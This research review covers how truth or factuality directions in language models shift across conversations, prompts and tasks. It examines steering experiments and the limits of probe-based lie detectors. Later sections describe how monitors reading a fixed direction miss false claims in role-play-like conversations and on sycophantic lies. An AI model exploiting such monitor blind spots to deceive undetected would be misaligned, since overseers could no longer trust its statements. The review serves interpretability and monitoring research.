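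Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well it separated generic questions after the conversation, which accounts for some of the stability of generic facts. But the order of the conditions was the same at every layer where they could reliably read factuality. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for factuality and ethics also flipped on opposite day. The researchers could not run the longer conversations on that model because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a preceding conversation.

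### Steering before and after

For the steering experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction at the token before the answer, because changing the activation at the answer itself is too late to change the answer. They fitted this direction to predict whether the true answer was "yes". With no conversation, steering along it made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the topic questions. The same steering made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation, but still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation.

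The paper compares only an empty context with the full conversation and shows the effect sizes only as arrows in a chart, so it is unclear when the reversal began. The result shows that one vector can have opposite effects in two contexts, but the experiment doesn't test whether the factuality direction itself influences the model's answers.

The effect of a steering vector can also persist through a conversation. *Model vs. User* (2026) measured how the values that models express drift between the first and last turns. When both the steering and the user pushed towards a value that the model did not prefer by default, difference-in-means vectors were among the methods with the least drift back, and in several cases their effect grew.

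### Fixed direction or fixed meaning

Lampinen and colleagues kept w fixed and measured how the statements' positions along it changed during the conversation. Their result therefore refutes the claim that w has a fixed meaning and a high score always marks a true statement. It does not show whether the model's direction for truth also changed.

A model that uses context sensibly should show some movement along a fixed direction. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, trained a probe on statements without context in Llama-2-7B, then placed premises before new statements. The probe's average probability for a statement rose from 0.50 to 0.78 after a supporting premise and fell to 0.24 after a contradicting one. But unrelated premises moved the probability 0.90 times as much as relevant ones, and strings of random characters moved it 1.04 times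 as much.

The flips may occur because w tracks what is true for the role the model is playing. On opposite day, the character knows the real answers and reverses them, so a single direction can fit both settings. In the chakras conversation, the character sincerely believes the false claims. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, which fits the swings during the argument and the success of replayed scripts. If so, the direction and its meaning could both be fixed, and "factuality" would be the wrong label for it.

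*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is evidence against a simple version of this, in which every role moves statements along w. Prompts, examples and fine-tuning all made models adopt historical personas without substantially changing the scores of truth probes. Emergent misalignment changed the scores more. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) treats a persona as a context that reorganises the relations among a model's other representations, which would allow the directions themselves to change.

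The other reading is that the model still separates true from false claims about chakras, but along a different direction from w. In the opposite day case, the first direction flipped, but refitting found another that worked both with and without the prompt. The flip was therefore a failure of one estimate and did not show that the model lacked a stable truth direction. Lampinen and colleagues did not include the long conversations when they refitted, so a direction that also works there may exist.

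Refitting the direction at every turn would help decide between the readings. Suppose that late in a conversation, the activation for a true answer minus the activation for the false one is (2, 1) for generic questions and (−1, 1) for topic questions. Projecting these differences onto the old direction, w = (1, 0), gives 2 and −1, so the topic questions appear to flip. Projecting them onto (1, 3) gives 5 and 2, so that direction sorts both kinds of question correctly. If the topic difference were (−2, −1), the opposite of the generic one, no single direction could sort both.

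A researcher can fit each new direction on generic and topic questions labelled by actual truth, then test it on questions left out of the fit. If the new direction classifies both kinds correctly, and differs from w by more than two estimates made at the same conversation turn differ from each other, the direction has rotated. If directions refitted on generic questions still match w, but no direction classifies new topic questions correctly, w has not moved and only its meaning has changed.

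### Refitting under a different prompt

The closest existing experiment varies the prompt rather than the conversation turn. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bare statements, and again after asking the model whether each statement was correct. For simple facts about cities, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Directions fitted under differently worded instructions were closely aligned, so adding an instruction changed the direction more than rewording it did.

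A low cosine is weak evidence that the useful direction has turned, though, because it counts differences along axes on which the activations hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight each axis by how much the activations vary, using their covariance matrix Σ:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

If the variances along two axes are 100 and 1, the probes (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of −0.6 but a cosine of 0.92 when weighted by variance, and they rank most statements alike. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. This may explain why the bare-statement probes of Poulis and colleagues lost accuracy sharply on the simplest facts only at certain layers, even though the directions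 looked nearly perpendicular. On counting tasks, the loss was consistently large.

### Truth directions across topics, phrasings and tasks

The idea of a general truth direction owes much to Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found in *The Geometry of Truth* that directions fitted to true and false statements carried over between topics and sentence structures. Earlier that year, Levinstein and Herrmann had reported that probes trained on affirmative statements could fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained this failure with a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true from false in any sentence, and the other does so with its sign reversed when the sentence contains "not". If a probe gives the second direction twice the weight of the first, a true affirmative statement scores 1 + 2 = 3, but a true negated one scores 1 − 2 = −1,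 so the probe labels it false.

The balance between these two directions depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one.

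Whether a truth probe works on negated statements also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes succeeded on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The standard for success was low, though: an AUROC (the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one) above 0.5. Wrong examples in the prompt hardly affected the probes, unlike the opposite-day instructions, but those examples came without an instruction to answer wrongly.

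Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and probes trained on one generally worked on the others. They also built two datasets of lies. In the sycophantic one, the model abandons its own answer for the one a user prefers. In the expectation-inverted one, a prompt asks for dishonest statements, so true statements count as lies. The table sets some of their results beside those of Poulis and colleagues:

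| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic, bare statements | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| One-step arithmetic, with an instruction | Simple facts about cities | 1.00 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |
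| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 | Ying and colleagues |

A probe trained on counting among five cities reached 0.82 on that task, so the 0.57 mostly reflects a failure of transfer. The result for expectation-inverted lies resembles the one for opposite day. With those labels, a probe that still tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked obedience to the prompt would score near 1. A score near 0.5 means the probe tracked neither.

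Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that no general direction exists. They trained probes on seven tasks to predict whether a model's answers were correct. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, and transfer worked mainly between similar tasks. But two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.4 would be far from orthogonal. Their stronger evidence is that no weighted sum of six tasks' directions matched a probe trained on the seventh.

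Ying and colleagues reply that a failed transfer may only mean that one task's data are not enough to find the general direction. A single probe trained on all their datasets did well on every one, including both kinds of lie. They also found directions that worked for only one kind of truth, and conclude that general and specific directions coexist. The general direction was better for detecting truth than for steering the model. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the specific directions strengthened that preference.

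### Monitors that read a fixed direction

A lie detector that reads w and flags low scores would have missed the false claims in the chakras conversation, because they scored as more factual than the true ones. Testing the detector on basic science questions during the conversation would not have revealed the problem, because those were still classified correctly. To reveal it, the test questions have to be about the topic under discussion.

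All the scores can also shift by the same amount, which the margin does not measure because b and any other shared offset cancel. Lampinen and colleagues saw such a shift in the consciousness conversation, where all answers moved somewhat towards the non-factual side. A monitor with a fixed threshold could then raise false alarms even if true answers still scored above false ones.

The position of the lie matters too. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly when the conversation continued after the lie. The probes read only the last token, which may carry little information about an earlier lie. Adding a closing request to check the conversation for lies greatly improved transfer, and an unrelated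 request to count letters helped less. However, the study centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which a monitor cannot do with a single new conversation.

Fixed directions can still be useful in settings close to those in which researchers fitted them. Bao and colleagues raised accuracy on trivia answers from 55% to 64% by keeping only the 80% that a probe classed as true. For longer conversations, training probes on many formats and roles should help, though Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may still evade a broadly trained probe. Researchers could also copy each factual claim out of the conversation and score it again without context. A large difference between the two scores would flag a claim whose position depends on the conversation, but it would also flag many legitimate claims, such as a summary of what the user has just said.
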